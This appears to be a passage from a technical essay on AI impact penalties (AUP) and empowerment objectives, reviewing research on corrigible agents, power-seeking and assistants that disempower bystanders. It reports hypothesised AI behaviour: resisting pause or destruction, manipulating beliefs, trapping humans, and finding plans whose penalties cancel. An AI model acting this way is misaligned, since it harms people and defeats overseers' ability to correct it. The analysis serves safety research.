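Here $s_0$ is the starting state. The agent now leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would hurt one of the others. Each value counts only up to its starting level, so convenience for five agents can't offset a loss to the sixth. The 2021 version of *Be Considerate* notes that the agent could still cause harm and then do just enough good to cancel it out.

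That version also includes an experiment in which two agents work at the same time and both need the only key to a factory. With a low $\alpha_2$, the acting agent keeps the key and scores −24, and the other agent can't finish and scores −123. Returning the key lowers the acting agent's score by 1 point and raises the other's by 90, so with $\alpha_1=1$ returning it is worthwhile when $\alpha_2$ exceeds $1/90$. Above $\alpha_2=1$, the acting agent lets the other go first. Their scores change from −25 and −33 to −33 and −25, so the total remains −58.

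In this level, a tiny weight on the other agent prevents nearly all the harm, and designers don't need to know the right weight precisely. When the agents worked one after the other, however, a high $\alpha_2$ lowered their average reward by making the first carry extra materials for the second. The simultaneous version replaces value functions with the reward the other agent receives at each step, so it no longer measures ability.

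If the agent receives the bonus only at the end, it may prefer never to finish when finishing would bring a penalty for the state of the kitchen. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that an optimal agent will finish if every task reward is negative, later rewards count in full, and some policy always reaches an end. These conditions hold in their gridworlds, but a designer can't rely on them everywhere.

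*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes an earlier method, intermediate between the proxy and direct measurement. The agent estimates another party's value by imagining that the two have swapped places. Because the agent judges the other's position by its own rewards, the method works only if the other party wants at least some of the same things. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman expected such methods to complement impact penalties, not replace them.

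### Increasing people's empowerment

Empowerment measures how much a party's actions can influence its own future, and it doesn't depend on any goal. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, give the standard definition:

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a\mid s)} I(A_T;S_T\mid s)$$

$A_T$ is a sequence of the person's actions over $T$ steps, and $S_T$ is the state at the end. The mutual information $I$ is how much an observer learns about the final state from knowing the actions, and the maximum is over all the ways the person could choose those actions. A person who can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes has an empowerment of $\log_2 8$, or 3 bits. If someone blocks four of those outcomes, it falls to 2 bits. Outcomes that would happen regardless of the person's actions don't add to empowerment.

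Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed in 2020 that an assistant should increase a person's empowerment. This should help her reach many different goals, so the assistant doesn't have to guess which one she has and risk pushing her towards something she doesn't want. In some of their experiments, increasing empowerment worked better than trying to infer the person's goal. Vivek Myers and colleagues developed ways to increase empowerment at larger scale in 2024.

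Ignoring goals also has a drawback, because a person may not care about much of what she can control. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues raised this objection. For example, eight light switches beside a bed allow 256 combinations and so provide up to 8 bits of empowerment, while the choice of whether to leave the house might provide only 1. An assistant that considered only empowerment would therefore give installing the switches priority over unlocking the door.

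Exact empowerment is also hard to compute. Du and colleagues instead used the spread of states a person would reach by moving at random, and other researchers count the states she could reach. Yang and colleagues calculate the mutual information for random movement, which is a lower bound on the maximum in the formula. They call it a lower bound on the influence she has under her own policy, but that isn't true in general. If she always makes the same moves, an observer learns nothing new from them, and the mutual information under her own policy is zero.

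In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham want a general-purpose AI to base its decisions on people's long-term power. They conclude from simple scenarios and a gridworld experiment that such an AI might be safer than one that maximises an ordinary reward. They expect it to let people correct it and to ask for confirmation before causing irreversible changes.

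Heitzig and Potham also expect the AI to sometimes manipulate people's beliefs, refuse to let people pause or destroy it, and redistribute power from some people to others. They aren't sure that this behaviour is undesirable, since the AI would do these things only when they increased total human power. That reasoning depends on the AI measuring human power correctly. If it overestimates how much people benefit from its help, it will resist being paused when people most need to pause it. Heitzig and Potham warn that flawed training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model of human behaviour, and they call for tests with real people in large environments.

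### When a second person is present

Most work on empowerment considered one assistant and one person. Yang and colleagues added a bystander. In their gridworlds, an assistant tries to increase the user's empowerment while the user and the bystander each head for their own goal. The two people don't compete for rewards, because each is rewarded independently for reaching their goal and both can stand on the same goal square.

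In one layout, the user starts in a corner behind a box. The assistant frees the user by pushing the box into a narrow hallway, trapping the bystander. The user would have done just as well if the assistant had stepped aside without pushing anything. The assistant could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but its objective gave it no reason to. In another layout, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it learned to do so more often as training went on.

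Yang and colleagues tested four layouts and four objectives, including empowerment and counts of reachable states. The bystander lost empowerment in every combination. They then made 110 variants of the hallway layout by moving the key and the goals. The empowerment-maximising assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 (96%). In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, and the assistant couldn't block it with the box.

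All 110 variants share the same walls, boxes and starting positions, with a narrow hallway and a user who begins in a corner, so the 96% does not estimate how often this would happen in homes or hospitals. Yang and colleagues say that disempowerment needs such a bottleneck. But bottlenecks are fairly common, and the assistant harmed the bystander even though the two people's goals did not conflict.

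The obvious remedy is to add the two people's empowerment together and maximise the sum. Yang and colleagues doubted that this would fully solve the problem, but the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 variants and had no significant effect on it in the rest. The bystander's reward also rose, but the user's fell significantly. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the assistant should serve its user first or everyone equally, which can't be determined from the empowerment formula.

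Yang and colleagues later added a theorem about the size of the harm. Suppose a trained assistant takes actions that trade the bystander's empowerment for the user's, and takes $\eta$ more of them than some reference assistant would. If each one reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least $\delta$, and the assistant's other differences from the reference restore at most $\epsilon$, the bystander's net loss is at least $\eta\delta-\epsilon$. This bound follows almost directly from its assumptions, and it doesn't predict how often an assistant will discover such trades.

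An AUP penalty would probably be too small to prevent this failure either, because an assistant that can pull the box out again keeps nearly all its own abilities when it leaves the box in the hallway. With direct measurement, designers can at least repair the objective once they notice that they have left somebody out.

### What designers would have to supply

Unlike AUP, a direct measure must identify people, or at least include value functions that represent them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues soften this requirement, since their agent doesn't need to know how many others there are. It still needs a distribution over the others' value functions, and in 2021 the researchers said they hadn't addressed how to acquire a realistic one. They suggested observing the environment, running simulations or asking large numbers of people. If the distribution is wrong, the agent may do harm while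 its designers believe it is being considerate.

Designers must also specify what people can do. Yang and colleagues point out that their combined objective requires the assistant to know every bystander's available actions, which may be unrealistic with more than a few bystanders. People's abilities also depend on the agent's future behaviour, so the agent must predict people who are also trying to predict it. The kitchen experiments avoid this problem because the agent finishes before anyone else starts. In the hallway experiments, simulated people follow a fixed path-planning method.

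People's knowledge is harder to model. Suppose an agent changes the password on its owner's bank account. She can still type any password, including the new one. A model that calculates her optimal policy from the true state of the world will show no change in her AU, because that policy includes typing the new password, even though she doesn't know it. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends an existing method to avoid some effects of this kind in certain cases, and describes the general problem as an open challenge.

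AUP also misses this, because the agent knows the new password. But once a direct measure includes people's beliefs, an agent can raise its score by changing those beliefs. It might persuade its owner to give up on goals she finds hard to reach, or make her overconfident in ways that an inaccurate model would count as ability.

The goals themselves are another choice. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* describes the robot's world model as containing a rule for how people would act under each possible set of goals. The robot uses this rule to estimate how capable each person is of attaining each goal. It then combines these estimates in stages:

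$$C_h^{g}(s)\;\rightarrow\; I_h(s)\;\rightarrow\; P(s)\;\rightarrow\; T\;\rightarrow\; L(s)$$

$C_h^g(s)$ is person $h$'s capability to attain goal $g$ in state $s$. Combining it across goals gives that person's power $I_h$, and combining $I_h$ across people gives the population's present power $P$. The robot then combines $P$ over time along each possible future to get $T$, and $T$ across possible futures to get the objective $L$. Each of these steps requires a decision that AUP doesn't face, because AUP never compares one person with another.

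These decisions can change what the agent does. Suppose one plan leaves Ana with an AU of 0.9 and Ben with 0.1, while another leaves each of them with 0.4. An agent that maximises the sum chooses the unequal plan, because its total is 1.0 rather than 0.8, while an agent that prioritises the worse-off person chooses the equal plan. If Ben's reward function is multiplied by ten, which doesn't change what he wants, the sums become 1.9 and 4.4, and the sum-maximising agent switches to the equal plan.

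Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this problem of scale. Designers could try to correct it with the caring coefficients, but there is no obvious way to find the right values. Somebody could also set a coefficient so that the agent deliberately makes a particular person worse off.

One variant requires less information. It rewards the agent for the share of other people's skills that they could still begin to use, without estimating how much reward those people would get. In a mail-room example, five colleagues may later need the only key. The agent can leave it in a nearby room that two of them can enter, in another room that four can enter, or in a distant common area open to all five. The agent chooses the first place when $\alpha_2$ is 1, the second when it is 5, and the third when it is 25.

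Counting skills this way avoids putting everyone's rewards on a common scale. But it treats every listed skill as equally important unless designers add weights, and it leaves out skills that aren't on the list. The list is short for a mail room, but drawing one up for ordinary life would take much of the knowledge of human values that Turner hoped designers could do without.

### Ranking control above attainable utility

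Aran Nayebi's corrigible agent combines a small amount of direct measurement with an extension of AUP. His basic model is a single round in which the agent can propose an action and wait for a person's approval, act without asking, or shut itself down. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term, from highest weight to lowest | How the agent scores |
|---|---|
| $U_1$, deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or shutting itself down |
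| $U_2$, access to the off-switch | Loses points for changing the expected chance that the switch works |
| $U_3$, truthfulness | +1 if all its statements are true, −1 otherwise |
| $U_4$, belief-based AUP | Loses points for changing expected auxiliary rewards |
| $U_5$, task | The ordinary value of the outcome |

The AUP term is

$$U_4=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\mathbb{E}_{S\sim b^{\varnothing}}\big[u^{(i)}(S)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S\sim b'}\big[u^{(i)}(S)\big]\right|$$

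The agent can't observe the whole state, so it works from beliefs. The belief $b^{\varnothing}$ is what it would expect after doing nothing, and $b'$ is what it expects after its move and any human reply. Each $u^{(i)}$ is an auxiliary reward between 0 and 1.

This formula compares expected rewards in the next state, whereas standard AUP compares the most the agent could achieve from that state. The formula therefore measures ability only if an auxiliary reward is itself a measure of ability. One of the auxiliary rewards Nayebi suggests meets this condition. It is the highest chance that outside events could switch the agent off within a set number of steps while the agent does nothing. Since people can be the ones who switch it off, this reward partly measures their ability to control the agent.

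$U_1$ and $U_2$ would give the agent a reason to wait for approval and leave the switch alone even if the auxiliary goals were a poor guide to what people can do. Nayebi's design also requires less modelling of people than a general measure of their power would, because it involves only one ability and one goal.

The AUP term is still needed because a person may approve an action without noticing that it will cause lasting damage, and the term should make the agent less likely to propose it. Nayebi also relies on the term when the agent says something true but misleading that leads towards an irreversible outcome, since $U_3$ checks only whether each statement is true. This reliance is a weak point, because misleading a person may harm her greatly while hardly affecting the auxiliary rewards.

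His theorem for a single round needs large enough gaps between the weights. If the task utility lies between $-B$ and $B$, the conditions are

$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\alpha_5$$

The number $|c_{\min}|$ acts as the smallest AUP penalty that must outweigh any possible task gain. With $B=1$, $\alpha_5=1$ and $|c_{\min}|=0.1$, the AUP weight must exceed 20. If the smallest relevant penalty is 0.001, the weight must exceed 2,000. Nayebi suggests rounding small penalties up to a fixed size, or ignoring those below a threshold, to keep the weights from becoming so extreme.

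The weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet these conditions when $|c_{\min}|$ is 0.1. With these weights, if the agent has learned its objective imperfectly or doesn't plan perfectly, the chance of a failure is at most about 11 times a combined measure of error. A combined error of 0.01 therefore limits the chance of failure to about 11%. Wider gaps would reduce this multiplier.

Nayebi's theorem for many rounds is much more restrictive than it first appears. It requires the safety margin for the AUP term, $|c_{\min}|\alpha_4-2B\alpha_5$, to exceed

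$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5)$$

The margin is smaller than $\alpha_4$. The sum in brackets is larger than $4\alpha_4$, because the first three weights are each larger than $\alpha_4$. Both can hold only if $8\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is below 1, so $\gamma$ must be below $1/9$. A discount factor that low makes the agent optimize almost entirely for the present round, whereas the AUP gridworlds used a discount factor of 0.996. The bound on failures also grows quickly with the number of rounds. At $\gamma=0.1$, ten rounds multiply the error term by about 1.1 billion.

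Nayebi separately proves that people can expect to benefit from the single-round agent, which doesn't follow from corrigibility alone. The proof assumes that the person always switches the agent off when, given what she knows, letting it act has lower expected task utility than shutting it down. It also assumes that immediate shutdown has a non-negative expected value. The result therefore relies on the person's judgement for much of the protection that Turner had hoped an impact penalty would provide.

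"Benefit" in this theorem means the expected value of $U_5$, the task utility. If $U_5$ leaves out something people care about, the agent can have a positive expected benefit while making them worse off.

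## When a shared environment ties the two abilities together

AUP needs far less information about people than measuring their attainable utility (AU) directly, but it protects them only if the agent's own AU changes noticeably whenever theirs falls by a large amount. Coupling is the degree and direction in which the two AUs change together when the agent acts. They can be coupled because the agent and people compete for the same scarce things, or because both depend on the same things to keep functioning.

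### Six cases

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the coupling between the two abilities. An agent and a human each start with an ability of 5, on a scale that makes the two comparable. The changes below are relative to the agent doing nothing, and $\lambda$ is 1.

| What the agent does | Agent's change | Human's change | Two-sided penalty | Increase-only penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
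| Seizes the human's resources | +3 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Destroys a resource both need | −3 | −3 | 3 | 0 (miss) |
| Makes a private improvement | +3 | 0 | 3 (false alarm) | 3 (false alarm) |
| Makes an improvement both can use | +3 | +3 | 3 (false alarm) | 3 (false alarm) |
| Helps the human | 0 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Harms the human without gaining | 0 | −5 | 0 (miss) | 0 (miss) |

Agent-reward AUP uses the increase-only penalty. Neither penalty applies when the agent harms the human without gaining anything, although this is the worst case for the human. How often this could happen matters a great deal for AUP.

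Each penalty is the same size for a joint improvement as for a seizure. If either action would earn the agent 2 points of task reward, both are worthwhile when $\lambda$ is below 2/3 and the agent does neither when $\lambda$ is above 2/3, so no value of $\lambda$ permits the improvement and prevents the seizure.

The private improvement is a false alarm only if the agent never uses its new strength against the human. Treating the change in the human's attainable utility as 0 already assumes this. Designers who can't predict the agent's policy might want the penalty.

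The same goes for some joint improvements. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* anticipates that an AI built to increase human power might widen the gap between its power and individual people's. If the agent's ability went from 5 to 11 and the human's from 5 to 6, the two-sided penalty would be 6, twice the penalty for the seizure. The human would be better off but would live alongside a much stronger agent.

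### Competition and common dependence

A single environment can contain both sources of coupling. Suppose an agent and a farmer share a valley with six fields and one river. Let $x$ be the number of fields the agent holds and $c$ the condition of the river, and suppose that

$$V^A=x+c,\qquad V^H=(6-x)+c$$

If the agent and the farmer each hold three fields and $c$ is 2, both have an AU of 5. When the agent takes one of the farmer's fields, its AU rises by 1 and the farmer's falls by 1. When it pollutes the river, both AUs fall. Whether the two AUs move together or in opposite directions therefore depends on what the agent does.

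If the agent takes two fields and also pollutes the river until $c$ is 0, its AU is still 5 because the extra fields make up for the dirty water. The penalty is therefore zero. But the farmer has lost the fields and the river, so the farmer's AU falls by four-fifths, to 1.

This happens even though every part of the plan affects both parties. The agent's gain and loss cancel in its own AU, but both are losses for the farmer. With many auxiliary goals, the two would have to cancel for nearly all of them, which is unlikely by chance. But an agent that searches for plans with a low penalty selects for this cancellation, and a factory that spreads over farmland while dumping its waste in the river is not an unusual plan.

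The direction can also reverse during a plan. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, described how this might happen with a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. At first it would gather general-purpose resources, perhaps by converting the Earth into computing hardware, which would be just as useful for making thumbtacks or pencils. Later it would spend those resources on paperclips and become steadily less able to do anything else. People would lose power while the maximiser gained it, and they wouldn't regain it when the maximiser's own power fell.

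Suppose the agent's average ability goes from 5 to 8 and back to 5. A penalty that only compared the end with the beginning would be zero. Under standard AUP, the step penalties add up to about 6 if waiting changes nothing. An increase-only penalty would add up to 3, all from the rise. Harris offered the story as a hypothesis that small experiments could test.

### When one side's gain is the other's loss

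In 2021 Jacob Stavrianos, working under Turner's mentorship, extended POWER from one agent to games with several players, where pure competition is the easiest case to analyse. In these games, a player's POWER has to depend on what the others do. For example, a member of a project team can get nearly anything she wants if her colleagues follow her instructions, and very little if they sabotage her work.

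Stavrianos used Bayesian games, in which each player $i$ privately learns a type $t_i$ that determines that player's goal. All the players then act at the same time. A strategy profile $\sigma$ specifies how each player would act for each type, and $\sigma_{-i}$ is the part of it that covers everyone except player $i$. Player $i$'s POWER is

$$\text{POWER}(i,\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\Big]$$

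where $f_i$ is the reward the player can expect from action $a_i$, given the player's type and the strategies of the others. In words, it is the best the player could do against the others' strategies, averaged over the goals the player might have.

A game is constant-sum if the players' rewards add up to the same number $c$ for all types and actions. Stavrianos proved that in such a game

$$\sum_i \text{POWER}(i,\sigma)\;\geq\; c$$

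with equality exactly when $\sigma$ is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player of any type could do better by changing only their own action. The proof is short. The best reward a player could get is at least as high as the reward the player's actual strategy earns, and the rewards from the actual strategies add up to $c$. The totals are equal only if every player is already responding as well as possible.

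Matching pennies is a simple example. An agent and a human each show one side of a coin. The human wins 1 point if the coins match and the agent wins 1 point if they differ, so $c$ is 1.

| Strategies | Human's POWER | Agent's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always show heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The agent chooses at random, the human always shows heads | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 |
| Both choose at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

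When both players always show heads, either could be sure of winning by responding correctly to the other, so each has a POWER of 1. They can't both win, but POWER measures how well one player could do with the other's strategy held fixed. When both choose at random, neither can exploit the other, and their total POWER falls to $c$.

The middle row counts against the proxy because the human loses half of their POWER when the agent stops being predictable, while the agent's stays at 1. The definition already assumes that the agent will respond as well as it can, so by playing better it can lower the human's POWER but not raise its own. AU has the same asymmetry, since only the human's AU depends on the agent's actual policy. So even in a purely competitive game, an agent can reduce what a human is able to do without any change in its own ability.

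One side's gain must equal the other's loss only under stricter conditions. The game needs to have two players and be constant-sum, with the same $c$ before and after the change, and both players need to be in equilibrium each time. Then

$$\Delta\text{POWER}_A=-\Delta\text{POWER}_H$$

In those circumstances, an increase-only penalty would be ideal because it would match every human loss exactly and leave the agent free to help. With more players, the agent's gain equals only the net loss of everyone else combined. If the agent gains 2 points, Ana could lose 5 while Ben gains 3.

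The constant-sum condition is also harder to satisfy than it looks, because the agent's goal must change whenever the human's does. If only the human's goal changed, the human's reward for at least one outcome would change while the agent's stayed the same, so their total for that outcome could no longer be $c$. The theorem therefore covers an agent that wants the exact opposite of whatever the human wants, but not an agent whose goal is unrelated to the human's, which is the usual worry about misaligned AI.

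This is easy to overlook because people often call contests over resources zero-sum. *zero sum is a misnomer* points out that payoffs in game theory have to be utilities. Theft only transfers property, but it is often far from zero-sum in utility. A thief who steals a hearing aid might sell it for the price of a meal, while the owner can no longer follow a conversation.

Stavrianos suggested that the theorem reflects a more general tendency he called power-scarcity, in which one agent's gain in POWER comes increasingly at another's expense as agents get better at taking their opportunities. He thought this fitted Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture, in which agents don't fight over resources until they are sufficiently advanced. The theorem supports him in constant-sum games, but the fall in total POWER doesn't mean there is less to win. In matching pennies, the players always win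 1 point between them, and total POWER falls as they improve because they have fewer chances to exploit each other's mistakes.

At the other extreme, all the players have the same rewards. Stavrianos suspected that total POWER would then equal the sum of what each player could have if everyone else cooperated perfectly. This can't be true of every equilibrium. Suppose two friends want to meet at one of two cafés. Each gets 1 point if they meet at the good one, 0.5 if they meet at the bad one, and nothing if they miss each other. If each expects the other at the bad café, neither can do better by going elsewhere, so each has a POWER of 0.5 rather than 1. Shared goals therefore don't guarantee that an agent and a person will have all the power they could have together.

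Most real cases lie between these extremes. *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, a follow-up to the constant-sum result, looks for a number that measures how aligned the players in any game are. One candidate is the covariance of their rewards, but this is zero whenever everyone's actions are fixed, even if the players want the same thing. The post develops another measure without claiming that it is the right one. It is still only a hypothesis that closer alignment makes POWER less scarce.

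### Independent goals on a small grid

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, took up the case that the theorem leaves out. They placed two learners on a grid, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI, and calculated the POWER of both in every state. The procedure has three steps:

1. The AI moves at random while the human learns an optimal policy $\pi_H$ for each of many reward functions $R_H$.
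2. The experimenters freeze the human's policies. The AI then learns an optimal policy $\pi_A$ for its own reward function $R_A$ against each frozen policy.
3. For each starting state, they calculate how much reward the two policies earn together, and average this over many pairs of goals.

The order represents an assumption that the AI learns much faster than the human, so that from the AI's point of view the human stands still. The two measures are

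$$\text{POWER}_H(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[V^{\pi_H}_{R_H}(s\mid\gamma,\pi_A)-R_H(s)\Big]$$

$$\text{POWER}_A(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[V^{\pi_A}_{R_A}(s\mid\gamma,\pi_H)-R_A(s)\Big]$$

The second formula averages the AI's AU, because the AI's policy is its best response to the human. The first formula gives only a lower bound on the human's average AU, which could be much higher. It measures what the human gets by keeping a policy that was optimal against an AI that moved at random, and that policy may be a poor response to an AI that now has a goal.

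Stavrianos's definition avoids this by letting each player respond as well as possible to the others. Harris and simonsdsuo needed a single answer for games with many steps, where each player's best policy depends on the other's and there may be several equilibria. Holding the human's policy fixed determines which policies to use.

The first world was a 3 by 3 grid. Each party could occupy any of the nine squares, including the one the other was on, so there were 81 joint states. A reward function gave each joint state a random reward between 0 and 1.

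When the human and the AI always had identical goals, the correlation between their POWERs across the 81 states was necessarily 1, because both receive the same reward at the same moment. The human benefited more from the AI's freedom of movement than from their own. The human's POWER was 0.9206 with the AI in the centre and the human in a corner, compared with 0.9139 when they swapped places.

When the goals were independent, the correlation fell to about −0.5. The human had the most POWER in the centre with the AI in a corner, and tended to have the least when the AI had the most options. The AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was, apparently because the AI could exploit the human's fixed policy so well. Harris and simonsdsuo call this instrumental misalignment by default, because neither party's goal included harming the other.

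They also tried mixtures, in which the two goals were identical with some probability and independent otherwise. The correlation between the POWERs stayed negative until this probability reached about 0.2. That figure depends heavily on how they mixed the goals. For example, an AI could share most of a person's goals but disagree with her about the outcome it values most, and then force her into a state she hates.

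The two can pass through each other, but they still compete because, as Harris notes, the experimenters drew a separate random reward for each joint state. When the AI moves one square, the human therefore faces a completely different set of rewards.

This explains all of the negative correlation. Suppose the human's goals concerned only the human's position, and the AI's goals only the AI's position. The human might want to reach the top left square, for example, wherever the AI was. Neither could then affect the other, so the human's POWER would depend only on the human's position and the AI's only on the AI's position. Across all 81 combinations, the correlation would be exactly zero.

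People do care where a robot is, and might want it out of the bedroom. But each party's goals in this experiment depend as much on the other party's position as on its own, which builds in a lot of interaction. The result therefore shows that parties with unrelated goals can end up competing, but not that they generally will.

### A maze where the two can block each other

Harris and simonsdsuo then moved to a maze with 31 open squares. They ran it under two rules. In one version the human and the AI could share a square, which gives 961 joint states. In the other they couldn't, which leaves 930 and lets one block the other's way. Goals were independent throughout, and the correlations between the two POWERs were:

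| Discount factor | Sharing a square allowed | Sharing a square forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Short-sighted parties competed less when the two were forbidden to share a square. Under this rule, each restricts the other's next move when they stand next to each other, so both have less POWER there and do better further apart. The distance between them therefore affects both in the same way, a small shared interest in a world where they mostly compete.

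Two of the states show that whether the human and the AI can share squares can reverse how the AI's position affects the human's POWER. The human stands in the same place in both states, while the AI is either beside the human in a corridor or at a junction, where it has more options. If the two can share squares, the human's POWER is 0.027 lower with the AI at the junction (0.653) than in the corridor (0.680). If they can't, it is 0.011 higher with the AI at the junction (0.651) than in the corridor (0.640). The AI probably has more POWER at the junction under both rules, so we couldn't tell from its gain whether the human had gained or lost POWER.

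Forbidding shared squares had the opposite effect on far-sighted parties. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, and an AI at its entrance can trap the human inside. The human's POWER was much lower in the two squares where this could happen. The AI's POWER was highest when the human was in one of those squares and the AI was two steps away from blocking the exit.

Harris and simonsdsuo were surprised at how suddenly this pattern appeared as they increased the discount factor. Below about 0.9, the chance to block the corridor didn't visibly increase the AI's POWER. The discount factor in the AUP gridworlds was well above that.

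In a comment on the experiments, Harris explained that the AI has to give up some of its own options to block the corridor, because it must stay at the exit. In this maze it prefers to keep its options open, but it still benefits from being able to trap the human. AUP would therefore respond differently at different stages:

- If the AI walks into a position from which it could block the exit, its POWER rises and both kinds of penalty apply.
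- If the human walks into the corridor while the AI waits nearby, the AI's POWER rises by the same route, but the AI has done nothing and incurs no penalty.
- If the AI then steps into the exit and traps the human, its POWER falls. A two-sided penalty applies, but an increase-only penalty doesn't.

The first of these is encouraging, because the penalty applies before the human loses anything. Turner's 2020 argument relies on this kind of early gain. The last counts against the increase-only penalty he adopted in agent-reward AUP, at least if that penalty used general POWER. If it used the agent's own task reward instead, the result would depend on whether trapping the human helped with the task.

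A longer planning horizon strengthened competition only when one agent could physically keep the other out. In Harris's earlier single-agent experiments, a short-sighted agent's POWER was highest at junctions all over a maze, while a far-sighted agent's was highest in a few central squares. He took this as a hint that far-sighted agents might compete over those squares. But when two agents could share squares, the correlation was weaker at the long horizon than at the short one.

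### From correlations to the effects of actions

A two-sided penalty works whether the correlation is positive or negative, so only the correlation's strength matters. The correlations in the maze are modest. Squaring them gives the share of the variation in the human's POWER that a linear relationship with the AI's POWER accounts for, which is 29% for the strongest correlation (−0.54) and 10% for the weakest (−0.32).

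Much of the rest comes from the human's own position. A human at a junction has more POWER than one at a dead end, but the human's position has little effect on the AI's POWER when the two can share squares. The AI couldn't pick the human up in these experiments. If it could, it might carry the human from a junction to a dead end with little change in its own POWER.

Stronger correlations wouldn't be enough either, because they compare all the states with one another, whereas AUP requires each action's effects on the two abilities to match. For example, in a world with ten states, the agent's ability and the human's might add up to 10 in nine of them, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1, while in the tenth the agent has 5 and the human has 1. The correlation across all ten is strong, at −0.90. But if the agent can move from the state where both have 5 to the tenth state, it can take away four-fifths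 of the human's ability without penalty.

Another limitation is that the human in the experiments is frozen. Real people who kept getting trapped in a corridor would stop going there, or would do something about the machine trapping them. The experiments rule this out, so they describe people facing an AI that has learned too quickly for them to respond, as Harris and simonsdsuo intended. Such a large difference in capability raises its own problems for AUP. Freezing the human also makes the correlations a poor guide to AI systems that people can still learn to deal with.

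The AI's behaviour before it had a goal also affected the results. In early tests, Harris found that the human was usually easier to exploit after learning alongside an AI with a fixed routine than alongside one that moved at random. All the published figures come from the random version.

The AI in these experiments also had no impact penalty. It followed the best policy for its own goal, and the human's POWER depends on that policy. An AUP agent would behave differently, perhaps by avoiding the corridor, and this would change the human's POWER in the affected states. A direct test could use the same maze to compare the penalty for each action open to an AUP agent with the change in what a human who adapts to the agent could achieve. The maze has fewer than a thousand states, so the calculation looks feasible.

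Harris describes the findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, not a systematic investigation. He and simonsdsuo ran hundreds of experiments and described only a handful, but they believe misalignment by default is easy to reproduce. They planned to release their code so that others could check this, but no independent replication seems to have appeared.

The nearest later work is an expanded version of the bystander experiments. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measure the effect of an assistant's behaviour directly. They write $J_B(\pi)$ for the bystander's empowerment added up over an episode in which the assistant follows policy $\pi$, with later steps counting for less. The harm that a trained assistant does is

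$$D_B=J_B(\pi_A^{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi_A)$$

where $\pi_A^{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, such as acting at random. The layout and the people's policies are the same in both terms, so any difference comes from the assistant. This is much closer to what AUP needs than a correlation across states.

The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated environments, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even when the layouts stayed the same. Giving the assistant more capabilities didn't always increase the harm, and Yang and colleagues suggest that a more capable assistant with the right objective could help its user with less harm to others. Like the valley with its fields and river, these environments don't fix whether the two abilities rise together or one rises as the other falls, and the assistant's choices have a large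 effect.

The experiment doesn't test the proxy, though, because it compares the user with the bystander and never calculates the assistant's own ability to achieve anything. The simulated people also don't adapt, a weakness it shares with the maze.

Yang and colleagues also criticise AUP for leaving out the effect of other people's actions. They point out that a place can remain accessible while somebody else controls whether a person gets there. Suppose an assistant takes over an office building's lift and ignores the buttons. A visitor may still reach every floor during the day, but only when the assistant happens to send the lift there, so her AU for reaching the third floor by noon falls sharply. An AUP penalty based on the assistant's own abilities would be small, because the assistant can still send the lift wherever it likes.

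## Whether people can lose their ability while the agent gains none

AUP does nothing to stop an agent that harms people without changing its own abilities. That gap would be tolerable if such harm were always minor. Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture (CCC) suggests that it usually is, because an agent that causes a catastrophe for people nearly always does so to gain power. But the escaped virus that Victoria Krakovna raised in her 2020 exchange with him is a catastrophe that brings the agent no power.

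### A virus that escapes

In Krakovna's example, a general AI is rewarded for designing new viruses in a synthetic biology laboratory. It accidentally lets one escape, causing a pandemic that kills most or all life on the planet but makes the AI no better at designing viruses. Krakovna pointed out that agent-reward AUP would penalise this AI for reading biology textbooks but not for causing the pandemic.

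A small calculation supports her point. Suppose the AI's attainable utility (AU) for designing viruses is 10 if it waits for a turn and 12 if it reads a textbook, which is the best thing it could do. If we ignore discounting, the finished formula divides the gain of 2 by what the AI would lose by waiting, which is also 2, so the penalty for reading is the full $\lambda$. If the AI is careless with the laboratory's waste and lets a virus out, its AU stays at 10, so the gain over waiting and the penalty are both zero.

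Krakovna also had a more general reason for doubt, which was that the global catastrophes people already worry about, such as pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change, don't require anyone to take over the world. She thought the world was fragile enough that a superintelligent AI could trigger one of them fairly easily. This is good evidence that people can lose nearly everything without a takeover, but weaker evidence that an AI would have a reason to cause such a loss, which is what the CCC concerns.

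### Whether a broader penalty would register the pandemic

The older two-sided penalty with random auxiliary goals, which Turner and colleagues tested in SafeLife, might do better, because a laboratory needs electricity, spare parts and people to deliver them. If a pandemic cut these off, the AI would lose nearly all its abilities.

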